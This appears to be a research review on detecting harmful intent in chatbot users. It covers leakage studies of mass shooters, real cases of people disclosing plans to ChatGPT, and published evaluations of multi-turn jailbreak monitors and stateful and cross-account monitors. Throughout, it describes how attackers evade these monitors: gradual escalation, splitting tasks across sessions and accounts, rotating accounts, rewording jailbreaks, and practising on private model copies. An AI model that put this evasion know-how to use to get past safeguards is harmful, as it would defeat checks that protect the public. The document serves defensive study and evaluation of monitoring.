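The 63 were not a random sample of the 160 shootings in that period. The researchers needed files with extensive background material, and they left out attacks that seemed spontaneous. The cases they kept had more deaths on average and were more likely to have happened in schools or places of worship. School shooters are unusually prone to leakage, so the 56% may be somewhat high for shooters in general.

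Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021), in *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, studied a larger group, the 170 people who carried out American mass public shootings with at least four deaths from 1966 to 2019. They found leakage in 46.5% of them. More than half of those who leaked threatened violence only in general terms, so only 35 of the 170, about one in five, revealed a plan for a shooting. Earlier studies Peterson and colleagues review report leakage in 58% to 87% of cases, generally in smaller groups.

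Their results show no sign that planning makes attackers discreet. Of the 46 shooters who had planned extensively, for instance by scouting locations or studying other shootings, 30 (65%) had leaked. The records may partly explain this overlap. The researchers worked from diaries, manifestos, court papers and news reports, and counted some missing information as a "no", so a thoroughly documented shooter is more likely to appear in the data as both a planner and a leaker.

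Leakage also did not become less common as people learned to watch for it. It occurred in 43.5% of cases before 1999, the year of the Columbine school shooting, and in 48.5% from then on, but the difference was not statistically significant. Better reporting in later years could have masked a real decline, though probably not a steep one.

#### The overlap with distress

The shooters who leaked were often suicidal, and Peterson and colleagues conclude that leakage is best understood as a cry for help. The breakdown of their figures below omits two shooters whom they do not classify.

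| Suicidality | Shooters | Leaked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal before the shooting | 53 | 35 | 66% |
| Intended to die in the shooting | 68 | 29 | 43% |
| Neither | 47 | 15 | 32% |

By this count, 121 of the 168 (72%) were suicidal in one sense or the other. The FBI's study had a similar result. *Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Huffman, 2024) quotes it as reporting that 30 of the 63 had earlier been suicidal and only five had shown no sign of it, with too little evidence to judge the other 28.

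Most of the evidence that dangerous people disclose is therefore evidence about dangerous people in distress. That is good news for a method that clinicians designed, as long as the danger is a shooting. It is less encouraging for biology and computer security. An extortion gang has more in common with the shooters who weren't suicidal, and only a third of those leaked. (Thinly documented cases again complicate this, because a shooter about whom little is known may count as neither suicidal nor a leaker, and that would make the link between the two look stronger than it is.)

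#### Samples chosen by outcome

All of these studies start with people who attacked and estimate how often they had leaked their intent beforehand. A monitor needs an estimate of how often people who leak go on to attack, which depends on how often harmless people say the same things. Threats and violent talk are common, while mass shootings are extremely rare.

To see how much this matters, take the 47% as the share of future shooters who would tell a chatbot they wanted to hurt people. Suppose also that one user in a million is planning a shooting and that 0.5% of everyone else says something similar out of anger or as a joke (both numbers are invented). The likelihood ratio is 47/0.5, or 94, and

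1/999,999 × 94 = 94/999,999, or odds of about 1 to 10,600

The cue flags almost half of the shooters, but nearly every user it flags would be harmless. OpenAI's human reviewers would need much more detail than the bare statement gives, such as a named victim, a date or a weapon.

Studying only past shooters also leaves out people who leaked their plans and were then stopped, so the true rate of leakage among people who intend an attack could be higher than 47%.

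Samples of mass shooters include people who told no one their plans, because the attack itself reveals who did it. Studies of known offenders in computer crime and secret weapons work include only people who were caught. They miss those who hid well, so they would tend to overstate how often attackers in those fields disclose their plans.

#### Telling a machine

Typing a plan into a chatbot may not count as telling a third party. Two thirds of the leakage that Peterson and colleagues recorded happened in person, to people such as partners, co-workers and classmates. The review *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide* uses a broader term, "leaking", for any statement or action that reveals an interest in an offence or preparation for it, and that others could have observed in time to intervene. By that definition, a question can be leaking even if the user never mentions a motive. The broader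 term fits chatbots better, but it also covers many more harmless people, including crime novelists.

### What three attackers or would-be attackers told ChatGPT

A 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida began writing to ChatGPT about his former girlfriend, who had ended their relationship in March 2026. According to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese account that draws on local reporting and the arrest warrant, he first discussed the relationship and then described increasingly specific violence. He wrote that he would kill her by the end of the month. He described waiting outside her gym with flowers, and shooting her and then himself if she refused to take him back.

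OpenAI's automated systems flagged the conversations, its reviewers read them, and the company reported him to the FBI, which passed the records to the county sheriff. Detectives compared the records with text messages he had sent the woman, judged the threat credible and arrested him on 29 May, about six days after the sheriff's office received them. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including stalking, and received eight years of probation. He had told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said that he owned none (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). Nobody can know whether he would have carried out the plan.

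He knew how to evade people. When the woman blocked his number, he kept calling and texting her from temporary ones. He also told ChatGPT that she didn't know about the threats. Yet for two months he apparently made no effort to hide the threats from the chatbot, perhaps because he didn't think anyone else might read them. Newspapers in several countries have since covered his arrest, so others in his position may be more careful.

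His case was also easy to judge because he specified a victim, a deadline and a method. His arrest is no evidence of how well OpenAI's flexible referral criteria work when a user leaves out these details.

The Tumbler Ridge attacker, whom OpenAI had banned months before the shooting in Canada, also disclosed a good deal. The attacker later concealed their identity with a second account, which OpenAI reportedly didn't connect to the first in time. A new account can hide who the user is even if they write as openly as before.

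The man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025 is closer to the poisoner who asks about a stained bath. He was a serving American soldier who shot himself just before the explosion, which injured several other people. Police said he had used ChatGPT while preparing. He asked about separate matters, including what the law allowed and where to buy things. Some questions sounded more worrying than others, but many people could have an ordinary reason to ask any one of them. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given publicly available information, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity.

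An FBI official described the case as the suicide of a decorated veteran who was struggling with post-traumatic stress and other problems. If so, the soldier was both distressed and dangerous, but the questions police described showed neither directly. He may have been hiding his purpose, or he may have been using ChatGPT like a search engine, where people rarely explain why they want to know something. A monitor faces much the same problem in both cases, except that a user who simply hadn't given a reason might answer honestly if the chatbot asked for one.

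### Four combinations

Users who may be about to do harm fall into four groups, depending on whether they are distressed and whether they conceal their intent. The evidence about these groups is very uneven.

| | Shows intent to the chatbot | Hides intent from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| **In distress** | OpenAI's tests of its self-harm and violence training; the Florida and Tumbler Ridge cases | The hospital charts of Busch and colleagues and the surveys of Hallford and colleagues, though these concern hiding it from people; the Raine case in part; possibly the Las Vegas case |
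| **Not in distress** | The 15 non-suicidal shooters who leaked in the data of Peterson and colleagues, though to people; openly malicious prompts in OpenAI's safe-completion tests | Companies' reports of individual attackers they caught, with no estimate of how many they missed |

Chatbot performance has been measured only on people who disclose their intent. OpenAI's published results for long and linked conversations cover distressed users who disclose, or at least simulated users whose risk became clear as they wrote. There are decent estimates of how many people hide suicidal thoughts from doctors and families, but no published test of whether a chatbot can tell when someone is hiding them. Most of the worry about biology and computer security concerns dangerous people who conceal their intent, and the evidence about them is anecdotal.

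Distressed users who conceal their intent (the upper right cell) probably offer the best test of whether intent inference can work without disclosure. Some users hide their distress for weeks and then admit it. The company then knows what their earlier messages meant, and can check whether a monitor reading only those messages would have flagged them. If it would not have, there is little reason to expect the same monitor to do better against someone who is trying harder to hide. A good result would be encouraging but not conclusive, because people who eventually admit their distress may have been giving more away all along than people who never do. This test is seldom possible with attackers, since they have no reason to confess later.

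## Monitors of a single conversation against attackers who adapt

Attackers seldom admit their intent, so researchers usually test monitors on simulated attackers. They give one language model a harmful goal, let it talk to a chatbot over several turns, and check whether the chatbot ends up helping. Because the researchers chose the goal, they know the intent behind every message.

A jailbreak is an attempt to get a chatbot to break its safety rules. A multi-turn jailbreak spreads the attempt over a conversation, so that no single message looks bad enough to refuse. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites tests in which human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time over several turns, against defences that had kept single-message attacks below a 10% success rate. Monitors that read the whole conversation do better in published tests, but some of those tests are easier than they look, and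 very few of the simulated attackers know anything about the monitor.

### Two readings and a risk score

*TRACE*, the defence that weighs an innocent reading of a conversation against a hostile one, is a chatbot trained to write a hidden four-step assessment before every reply.

1. The model lists any of 11 manipulation cues and the turns where they occur. Some are social, such as claiming authority or invoking distress (which a support system would treat as a reason for care). Others concern structure, such as narrowing from a broad subject to harmful detail, or splitting a task into parts. The rest cover fictional framing, playing down the harm, exploiting an earlier refusal, and disguising the request.
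2. It scores the innocent and the hostile reading separately, each from 1 to 10, so an ambiguous conversation can get 5 for both.
3. It gives the conversation a risk score from 1 (harmless) to 5 (openly harmful). A 3 means that the conversation is heading towards harm, but an ordinary answer to the latest message would still be safe. A 4 means that an ordinary answer would itself be harmful.
4. The risk score determines the action. At 1 or 2 the model answers in full ("allow"), at 3 it gives only general information ("caution"), and at 4 or 5 it declines.

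When the poisoner asks about the stained bath, the model would detect no cues and might score the innocent reading 9 and the hostile reading 1. After the questions about closed rooms and sleeping people, it might detect gradual escalation and change the scores to 3 and 7 (all four scores are invented). It would then answer cautiously or decline, depending on what the latest question required.

The innocent reading matters most in unclear cases. When the hostile reading scored 5 or 6, the model moved from declining towards answering in full as the innocent reading's score rose from 2 to 8. This helps novelists and chemistry teachers get answers, but an attacker can raise the same score with a good cover story.

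To train the model, its designers collected 4,000 conversations by running five kinds of automated attack. They added 2,400 everyday conversations and the 600 sensitive but harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the assessments the model learned from. On a sample of 200, two people agreed with Claude about the right action fairly often, though less often than they agreed with each other.

The designers then trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate the assessments. In a second stage, they rewarded it for correct risk scores, correct cues and replies that suited the action. They penalized a risk score one point too low twice as heavily as one that was one point too high, because they considered missing an attack the worse mistake.

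### What the attacks achieved

The test used 120 harmful goals that weren't in the training data, and seven kinds of attack, two of them new to the model. The attacker usually had several attempts at each goal. The strongest of the six rival defences was STAIR, which also reasons about safety before it answers but was trained only on single messages.

| Kind of attack | No defence | STAIR | *TRACE* |
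|---|---|---|---|
| Plans by several cooperating models | 90.8% | 44.2% | 20.8% |
| Gradual escalation | 74.2% | 10.0% | 14.2% |
| Approach through related people or things | 45.0% | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| Search through chains of questions | 98.3% | 42.5% | 21.7% |
| Forged documents | 86.7% | 69.2% | 1.7% |
| Growing commitments (not in training) | 80.8% | 24.2% | 20.0% |
| Analogies (not in training) | 48.3% | 20.0% | 19.2% |
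| Average | 74.9% | 31.4% | 14.5% |

An adaptive attacker is likely to try something new, so the two unfamiliar attacks are the most informative. They succeeded an average of 19.6% of the time against *TRACE* and 22.1% against STAIR, a difference of six successes out of 240. The five familiar attacks averaged 12.5% against *TRACE* and 35.2% against STAIR, so most of the lead over STAIR came from the kinds of attack used to train the model.

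The new model is still much more helpful than STAIR with harmless requests on sensitive subjects. It complied with 93.3% of them, about as many as with no defence, while STAIR complied with 53.1%. For example, STAIR refused to help a composer write a theme for an erotic film. A defence that refuses nearly half of such requests will stop many attacks whether or not it can distinguish them from harmless requests.

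However, those harmless requests were single messages. A vaccine researcher whose questions become more specific over an hour is a harder case, because questions becoming more specific is one of the cues. The training data included short harmless conversations with this pattern, but the over-refusal tests didn't.

The model flagged at least one cue in 4% of first turns in the attacks and 85% of seventh turns. It flagged almost no cues at any point in ordinary conversations. This is roughly the pattern one would hope for from a monitor that tracks how a conversation develops, since a patient attacker starts with something innocent.

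Some of the rise probably comes from which conversations last seven turns. In at least two of the attacks, a conversation ends as soon as the attacker succeeds, so the model has been resisting in a disproportionate share of those that reach a seventh turn. Continuing after a refusal is itself a cue to the attacker's intent, so the 85% may overstate how much a skilled attacker would have revealed by then.

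Attackers also succeeded more often when they had more tries. The designers tested a program that invents its own single-message attacks, and it succeeded on 11.7% of the goals within three tries and 38.3% within ten. Each try was a new conversation, so the model had no record of the earlier ones. This lack of records would also help attackers who spread a task over several sessions.

The designers also measured how much the defence increased the effort an attacker needed for each success. That effort rose 122-fold for forged documents but only about threefold for analogies, one of the unfamiliar attacks. Tripling the effort might discourage someone typing by hand, but it adds little work for someone running software.

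#### A public list of cues

*TRACE* acknowledges that an attacker who knows the 11 cues could write messages that avoid them. The paper prints the cues' full definitions and the tests for choosing between neighbouring risk scores. It also releases the model, so an attacker could practise on a private copy. The paper ran each of the seven attacks as its creators had published it, so none of them used any of this material.

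An attacker can stop claiming to be a doctor more easily than they can avoid narrowing the conversation towards the detail they need. An attacker who knows how the monitor works would probably leave it only two or three structural cues, and it would be useful to know how well the model does with those alone.

### Mistaking length for intent

A monitor would not need a list of cues if attacks had a recognisable overall shape. To test whether they do, *PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) simulated 7,525 gradually escalating attacks on four chatbots. About 70% of the attacks succeeded.

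They turned each message into a point in a mathematical space, using methods that place similar messages close together, so that a conversation became a path. They measured features of the path, such as its length, how direct it was and whether it doubled back, and trained simple classifiers to predict from these whether the attack would succeed.

The classifiers reached an AUC of 0.99, but they had mostly learned to tell short conversations from long ones. Attacks stopped once they succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while failed attacks ran to the limit of eight. If every success took three turns and every failure eight, length alone would give an AUC of 1. Removing the number of turns from the data made no difference, because a conversation with more turns also has a longer path.

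Ozmen and Majumdar then kept only the attacks that lasted at least six turns and used the first six turns of each. The AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, and to 0.61 with only the first two turns. They estimated that length accounted for about 95% of the original signal.

The classifiers still have some ability to pick out successful attacks, but it is weak. About 22% of all attacks in the six-turn test succeeded, compared with 29% to 32% of those the classifiers picked out. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 to 1.7, not far above the 1.2 for people trying to spot lies.

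The study also compared successful attacks with failed ones, so it included no ordinary users. The classifiers estimate whether a conversation already known to be an attack will succeed. This might help a company decide which known attackers to interrupt first, but it doesn't show whether somebody asking about a bath is an attacker.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) also found the problem with length in CoSafe, a collection of 1,800 conversations. Every gradual attack in CoSafe has three user messages and every comparison conversation has one, so counting user messages separates them perfectly.

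They built a replacement in which every conversation has eight turns and each attack has a harmless twin on the same topic. Matching length and topic didn't remove every accidental clue. In the conversations about collecting personal information, the attacks were about fictional people, while the harmless twins were about historical figures such as Marie Curie. The name-spotting software could recognise the historical figures more often, which made the harmless conversations look riskier.

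On a reworded version of these conversations, a simple formula that combined three signs of accumulating risk had an AUC of only about 0.60. A network trained on the same material reached 0.92 on a separate set of 750 attacks by people and 222 ordinary chats, each with three user messages. This is a good result for a network that had never trained on attacks written by people, although the attacks and the ordinary chats presumably differed in subject as well as intent.

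A monitor that had learned to treat long conversations as suspicious would be especially likely to wrongly flag people in distress, because some of them talk to a chatbot for hours. A monitor trained on the simulated attacks in *PSYCHOPASS* could instead learn to treat short conversations as dangerous, only because the attackers stopped when they got what they wanted.

### How much the earlier turns add

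Two other monitors better show what reading beyond the latest message contributes. *THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that needs no training. It scores the latest message from 1 to 5, then raises the score if the earlier conversation looked malicious or the chatbot's previous reply might have helped with something harmful. The history counts fully when the latest message scores 1 and not at all when it scores 5. The monitor adds a further penalty if the score keeps rising from turn to turn.

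In tests with two kinds of attack on two small models, the monitor cut the attack success rate from 73–100% to 0.2–4.0%. With one kind of attack, it did not refuse the first turn in over 70% of cases and caught the attack only later, so a monitor that read only the opening message would have missed those attacks.

When Ma and colleagues shuffled the earlier messages, attack success rose from 0.7% to 1.3% on one model and from 0.8% to 1.2% on the other. The monitor apparently relied more on suspicious material anywhere in the conversation than on the order of the messages. An attacker who avoided such material altogether might succeed more often than these figures suggest.

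The monitor refused 12% of harmless test prompts on one model and 19% on the other, about three percentage points more than with no defence. Once it refuses, it also refuses everything in the rest of that conversation. This helps against attackers who try to recover from a refusal, but it would be a terrible way to treat a suicidal person who had just written something alarming. Ma and colleagues accept that the rule may be too strict for a general chatbot. They also warn that attacks designed around their monitor's instructions or scoring could succeed more often.

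*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly how much it helps to connect turns. Its monitor extracts 15 kinds of fact from a conversation, such as whether the user has set a harmful objective, and checks them against ten fixed rules. Four rules cover a single exchange and six connect neighbouring turns. Both sets use the same facts, so any difference between their results comes from connecting turns.

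Across three collections with 5,666 conversations to catch, the six connecting rules found 381 that the other four rules had missed, and added only 20 false positives. The improvement is modest, at about 7% of the total. That figure probably understates the value of context, because some of the 15 facts summarise earlier turns and the single-exchange rules can use them.

None of the ten rules can flag a user for questions alone, because each also requires evidence that the chatbot gave substantive help. The monitor can hold back a reply while it checks. *SpecGuard* therefore partly judges the chatbot's answers, which may be one reason it caught so many of the conversations it was meant to catch (between 91% and 98%).

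Its false positive rates, from 3% to 11%, are hard to apply to ordinary users. In two of the three collections, a conversation counted as a positive only if the chatbot gave an unsafe reply, so the negatives could include failed attacks, which are not typical of what people type into a chatbot.

### Attackers who study the monitor

Researchers call attackers "adaptive" in two senses. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) uses the word for multi-turn attacks that respond to the chatbot's replies. Several of the attacks on *TRACE* are adaptive in this sense because they rephrase a request after a refusal. In the stronger sense, an adaptive attacker designs the attack around a particular monitor.

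Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used attacks tailored in this stronger sense to break 12 published defences. The attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences, although most had originally reported rates near zero. The study didn't test the monitors described above, which came later. But the low attack success rates for *TRACE* and *THRD* come from tests with ready-made attacks, and the broken defences had also looked strong in such tests.

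Some later defences have faced harder tests. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) had human testers attack a system meant for real use, with support from the security company HackerOne. British and American government institutes and the research group FAR.AI also attacked versions of it. Human testers can learn from a refusal and try ideas that aren't in a training set, so these tests are much closer to what a company would face.

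*AttriGuard* (2026) adapted the attack method of Nasr and colleagues to test a defense against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. The defense therefore has to identify a planted instruction, not a user's intent. The attacker had 200 attempts per case, and 500 in an extended test. Few attacks succeeded, and in those that did, the planted objective looked like a plausible part of the task the user had requested.

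This fits the argument that an adversary can imitate a harmless user. It is also somewhat reassuring for the defender, because an attacker limited to plausible parts of a legitimate task may have to give up a lot.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) found evidence that disguising an attack can weaken it. Part of this defence compares each message with known jailbreaks. In one experiment, a language model reworded 1,440 jailbreaks to make them less similar to the known ones. Of these, 232 passed the comparison, 48 also passed the next check, and 20 (1.4%) got harmful help. The original versions had succeeded 4.9% of the time.

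But the attacker in that experiment targeted only the first check and stopped rewording a message once it passed. A determined person would keep rewording the message until it passed the second check too.

Monitors of whole conversations have mostly not been tested against attackers who adapt. Li and colleagues say their monitor is meant for an adaptive adversary, but they tested it on recorded conversations, where the attacker can't react to the monitor. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) leaves out attackers who optimise against its detector's score, noting that such attackers would also have to keep the conversation coherent and still get the harmful answer. These extra requirements may make conversations harder to disguise than single messages.

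Mishra and colleagues included some evasive variants of their simulated attacks. But nobody appears to have published a test in which skilled attackers could study the cues that a whole-conversation intent monitor uses and practise against it for as long as they liked. Until somebody does, the 14.5% for *TRACE* is best read as a success rate for attackers who haven't studied the defence. The rate for those who have is probably a good deal higher, though the experiments on disguise suggest it needn't be as high as 90%.

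### What simulated users leave out

In these tests, as in OpenAI's distress evaluations, researchers decide in advance what danger looks like and create conversations that contain it. A model can then score well by learning the researchers' idea of a dangerous user, which real users may not match.

The simulated attackers may also share a writing style. The main attacker in the tests of *TRACE* was Qwen3-32B, an open model that had also played the attacker in two of the three pairings that supplied the training conversations. Some of the success against the two unfamiliar kinds of attack could therefore come from recognising how Qwen writes.

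A classifier that does well on simulated conversations can do much worse when people write the attacks. Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, had an AUC of almost 1 on conversations that Mishra and colleagues simulated, but only 0.70 on a set that included attacks by people. Another classifier, Qwen3Guard, stayed at almost 1 on both, so a company couldn't have predicted from the simulated test that only Llama Guard 3 would do worse on the second set.

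Neither OpenAI's distress evaluations nor the jailbreak tests measure how a monitor performs on real users, nearly all of whom are harmless and some of whom ask alarming questions for their work. On the collection of attacks that approach a goal through related topics, *SpecGuard* caught 91% of attacks and flagged 3.6% of the other conversations. If it kept those rates in a setting with one attack per 10,000 conversations, an invented figure, it would flag about 400 harmless conversations for every attack it caught. A benchmark in which more than half of the conversations are attacks doesn't show this problem.

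A company could measure its false positives by having people review a sample of flagged conversations, though this would somewhat reduce users' privacy. Counting the attackers it missed would be much harder. Reviewers could read thousands of unflagged conversations without finding an attacker, and they might not recognize one who seemed to be asking only about a stained bath.

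## Tasks split across sessions and accounts

The poisoner could ask about the stained bath from one account and about closed rooms and sleeping people from another. A monitor that reads each conversation in full would then have two short conversations, one of them ordinary, and nothing to connect them.

*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, sorts 45 attack methods by how the attacker organises the harmful intent. That organisation determines how much a monitor needs to observe. Many methods combine more than one kind of organisation.

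| Kind of attack | What the attacker does | What a monitor has to read together |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue escalation | Uses earlier messages to make a later request seem natural | One whole conversation |
| Strategy refinement | Keeps the goal fixed and plans or revises the route to it | One whole conversation |
| Trajectory branching | Runs several related conversations and pursues the promising ones | All the branches, and how they relate |
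| Session splitting | Requests parts of the task in separate sessions and combines the answers elsewhere | Every session involved |

The researchers tested only escalation and refinement, because they found no branching or splitting attack that suited a controlled experiment. The last two rows therefore come from reasoning about how such attacks work.

One experiment helps explain why reading a whole conversation is useful. Li and colleagues put the same harmful requests to four chatbots in three ways: outright, repeatedly with small changes of wording, and after a gradual build-up from safe topics. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, complied with 12% of the outright requests, 18% of the repeated ones and 71% of those with a build-up. The conversations with repeated requests were about as long as those with a build-up, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.

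The build-up is therefore a signal that is hard for attackers to suppress, because those who skip it to look harmless succeed much less often. They can get around this by splitting the task between sessions and asking only for parts that the chatbot would give to anyone.

### How innocent the parts look

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measures how much splitting a task helps an attacker and how well a monitor can detect the splitting. It addresses cases like the Las Vegas explosion, where the attacker asked ChatGPT about separate matters.

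The experiment used questions that a safe chatbot would refuse and that an attacker's own weaker model couldn't answer. About 1% of the multiple-choice biology questions generated for it met both conditions, which left 50. A weak model without safeguards then broke each question into smaller ones, sent those to a protected chatbot, and worked out an answer from the replies.

GPT-5 answered correctly 1.3% of the time when the attacker asked the questions directly, 18.7% with the best jailbreak, and 50.6% when the attacker split the questions. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so splitting gave the attacker real help, though the answers were still wrong about half the time.

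The benefit also depended on the attacker's own model. Qwen3-235B, which anyone can download, scored 73% both with and without GPT-5's help. A monitor on GPT-5 would have provided very little protection against an attacker with a model that strong, at least on these questions.

Brown and colleagues tested detection by giving single requests to Llama Guard 3, the safety classifier that did much worse on attacks written by people than on simulated ones. It had to distinguish parts of the refused questions from parts of similar questions that chatbots answer freely. Its AUC was 0.71 on jailbreaks but 0.60 on the parts, not far above guessing. Training it on a fifth of the requests raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76.

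That training gave the defender an advantage, since real attackers don't provide examples in advance. The classifier still ranked a part of a harmful question below a part of a harmless one about a quarter of the time. Some of these errors may be unavoidable, because a harmful question and a harmless one can share a part.

### Keeping the most suspicious requests

A company can also use a stateful monitor, which judges each new request in light of the user's earlier ones. The simplest version might reread the user's last 30 requests, but an attacker can push a request out of view by sending 30 harmless ones after it. Brown and colleagues built a buffer of past requests that is harder to clear this way.

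1. The retrained classifier scores each request for suspicion.
2. The system keeps the 30 highest-scoring requests from the user's whole history, however old they are.
3. When the user sends a new request, a language model reads the kept requests together and decides whether the user is harmful.
4. If it decides that they are, the system refuses their later requests.

The buffer raised the AUC of the open model Llama 3 70B from 0.71 to 0.86. When the small retrained classifier used the buffer, its AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Most of the benefit therefore seems to require a model that can infer how the requests fit together.

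An attacker can still pad their history with harmless requests, and Brown and colleagues found that this raised false positives considerably for every classifier they tried. The padding makes the attacker look more like an ordinary user, so the monitor has to lower its threshold to keep catching them.

In one test, one request in 100 was harmful and the monitor had to catch 90% of the harmful cases. The buffer's flags were correct 13% of the time, compared with 1.5% when the classifier judged each request alone. The buffer's figure was similar (17%) when one request in 4,000 was harmful, so it handles heavy padding far better than the classifier does. At both rates, more than four in five of the buffer's flags were wrong, though the exact share depends on the mix of users in the test.

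Long histories also make harmless people look more suspicious. A chemistry teacher's 30 most alarming questions out of 4,000 will look worse than the 30 most alarming out of the first 100.

#### The buffer and the safety summary

OpenAI's safety summaries are for rare, high-risk situations, so they would probably miss the early question about outdated hospital software. The buffer ranks a user's requests against one another, so it would keep that question unless the user had asked 30 worse ones.

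The drawback is that the company has to keep up to 30 of each chatbot user's requests word for word, while a safety summary records much less information about far fewer people.

The buffer would also work poorly for someone in distress. It would keep their most alarming sentences indefinitely and could easily drop a later message about having seen a doctor. Its only response is to refuse further requests, which would be especially unhelpful to that person. OpenAI's summaries, by contrast, expire and lead to a more careful answer.

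Both methods work only if the user returns on the same account. Someone in crisis has little reason to switch accounts, so OpenAI can link sessions with almost no extra effort when it uses summaries for self-harm. An attacker does have a reason to switch, and Brown and colleagues accept that a determined one could rotate accounts. But they point out that each new account takes effort and perhaps another payment method, and that the switching may itself look unusual.

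### Grouping requests from different accounts

A monitor could also compare requests from different accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built one that groups requests by subject, regardless of who sent them.

The researchers first built the attack they wanted to catch. A supervising model splits a computer-security exercise into narrow jobs that look like ordinary engineering and gives each one to a separate agent running GPT-5.2, which isn't told the overall aim. The supervisor solved none of a set of hard exercises by itself, but solved 37% to 40% of them with the agents' help. A monitor that read one agent's work at a time caught only about 20% of these attacks, although it nearly always caught attackers who split a task within a single conversation.

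The new monitor starts by giving each request a suspicion score, as before. It then turns the request and its context into a point in a mathematical space, as *PSYCHOPASS* did with messages, and adds it to the nearest cluster of earlier requests from any account. Once a cluster has enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one campaign. The monitor adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

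| Harmless conversations for each attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One context at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Clusters across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | One context at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Clusters across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

Clustering helps, but with 272 attack conversations among 27,200 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 1.47% means a refusal in about 400 harmless conversations. Attackers on a real service would be far rarer than one in 100, and Brown and colleagues found that the advantage of clustering narrowed as the harmless traffic grew.

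They also ran a test similar to the one missing for monitors of single conversations. For two months, six testers who could see the monitor's suspicion scores and clusters attacked successive versions of it. The testers found that changing names and vocabulary could scatter one attack across several clusters, so the researchers changed the monitor to search related clusters together. The monitor caught 82% of the 644 sessions in which testers tried to fool it with faked approvals.

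The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same attack under new accounts. An adaptive attacker who practises on the live system therefore leaves evidence there, but can avoid this by practising on a private copy. Brown and colleagues conclude that someone who works very hard at disguise can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

### Two worlds with the same requests

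Suppose one account asks how to list the files in a folder, a second asks how to compress files, and a third asks how to upload a file to a server. The accounts could belong to three students doing homework, or to one person who combines the answers on their own computer into a program that steals documents. The company receives the same messages from the same accounts in both cases, so any rule it applies will allow or block the same requests.

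Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. The proof holds even for a more capable monitor, because anything the company calculates from the messages, including draft answers and the model's internal activity, is also the same in both worlds.

If nobody can link the attacker's accounts, any telltale combination of requests exists only in the attacker's own notes.

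#### The limit with one attempt

The company can still block some requests and accept that it will turn away harmless people too. Sun and colleagues worked out the best result it could get. They compare each request from the attacker with matched requests, which are harmless users' requests for the same piece of help. If the attacker gets one attempt at each piece, the lowest attack success rate that any monitor can achieve, on the task it protects least well, is

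attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

B is the average number of matched requests the company blocks during one attack. D measures how much harmless demand there is for what the attacker needs. For each harmful task the company wants to prevent, we count the matched requests for the piece that has the fewest, and D is the sum of those counts. The "max" only keeps the result from falling below zero.

Suppose a task has three pieces, for which harmless people send 40, 25 and 10 matched requests (invented numbers). The attack fails if any piece is missing, so the company should block the piece with the fewest matched requests, which makes D 10. It can't tell the attacker's request from the other ten, so it has to block them all to be certain of stopping the attacker. If it is willing to block only one matched request per attack on average, it can block that piece in one attack out of ten, chosen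 at random. The attacker then succeeds 1 − 1/10, or 90%, of the time.

#### The limit with retries

People who get a refusal can try again, perhaps from a new account. The limit then becomes

attack success = max(0, 1 − b/(d(R − (R − 1)b)))

R is the number of attempts that anyone gets at each piece, including the first. The company blocks a share b of all matched requests, counting repeats. The symbol d is D expressed as a share, the fraction of harmless users' needs that fall on the least requested piece of each task. With R = 1, the formula reduces to 1 − b/d, which is the earlier limit in shares instead of counts.

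If d is 0.25 and the company blocks 1% of matched requests, no monitor can push attackers' success with one attempt below 1 − 0.01/0.25, or 96%, without blocking more harmless requests. With five attempts, the denominator is 0.25 × (5 − 4 × 0.01) = 1.24, and the limit rises to 1 − 0.01/1.24, or about 99%. The table gives the limit for other values of b and R, with d still at 0.25.

| Matched requests blocked | One attempt | Two attempts | Five attempts | Sixteen attempts |
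|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 98% | 99% | 99.7% |
| 5% | 80% | 90% | 96% | 99% |
| 10% | 60% | 79% | 91% | 97% |
| 25% | 0% | 43% | 75% | 92% |

Retries help attackers in this formula because the company has to refuse every attempt, and harmless users also try again after a refusal. A harmless user who is refused five times counts as five blocked requests. If the company counted only the users who never got an answer, and kept those to 1%, retries would not change the limit, but it would still be 96%, which is already a failure.

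### What the tests found

Sun and colleagues tested real monitors on 91 programming tasks in computer security. Two commercial models had refused these tasks outright, and the attacker's own model couldn't complete them alone. The tasks needed 365 pieces in total, and the researchers collected 11,393 matched requests for them. They compared ten policies, including no defence. A policy could block at most 1% of matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

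None of the ten reliably stopped attacks within those limits. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, every policy within the limits let through at least 99% of attacks on the first attempt and all of them by the second. A version of the monitor that clusters requests across accounts blocked almost nothing.

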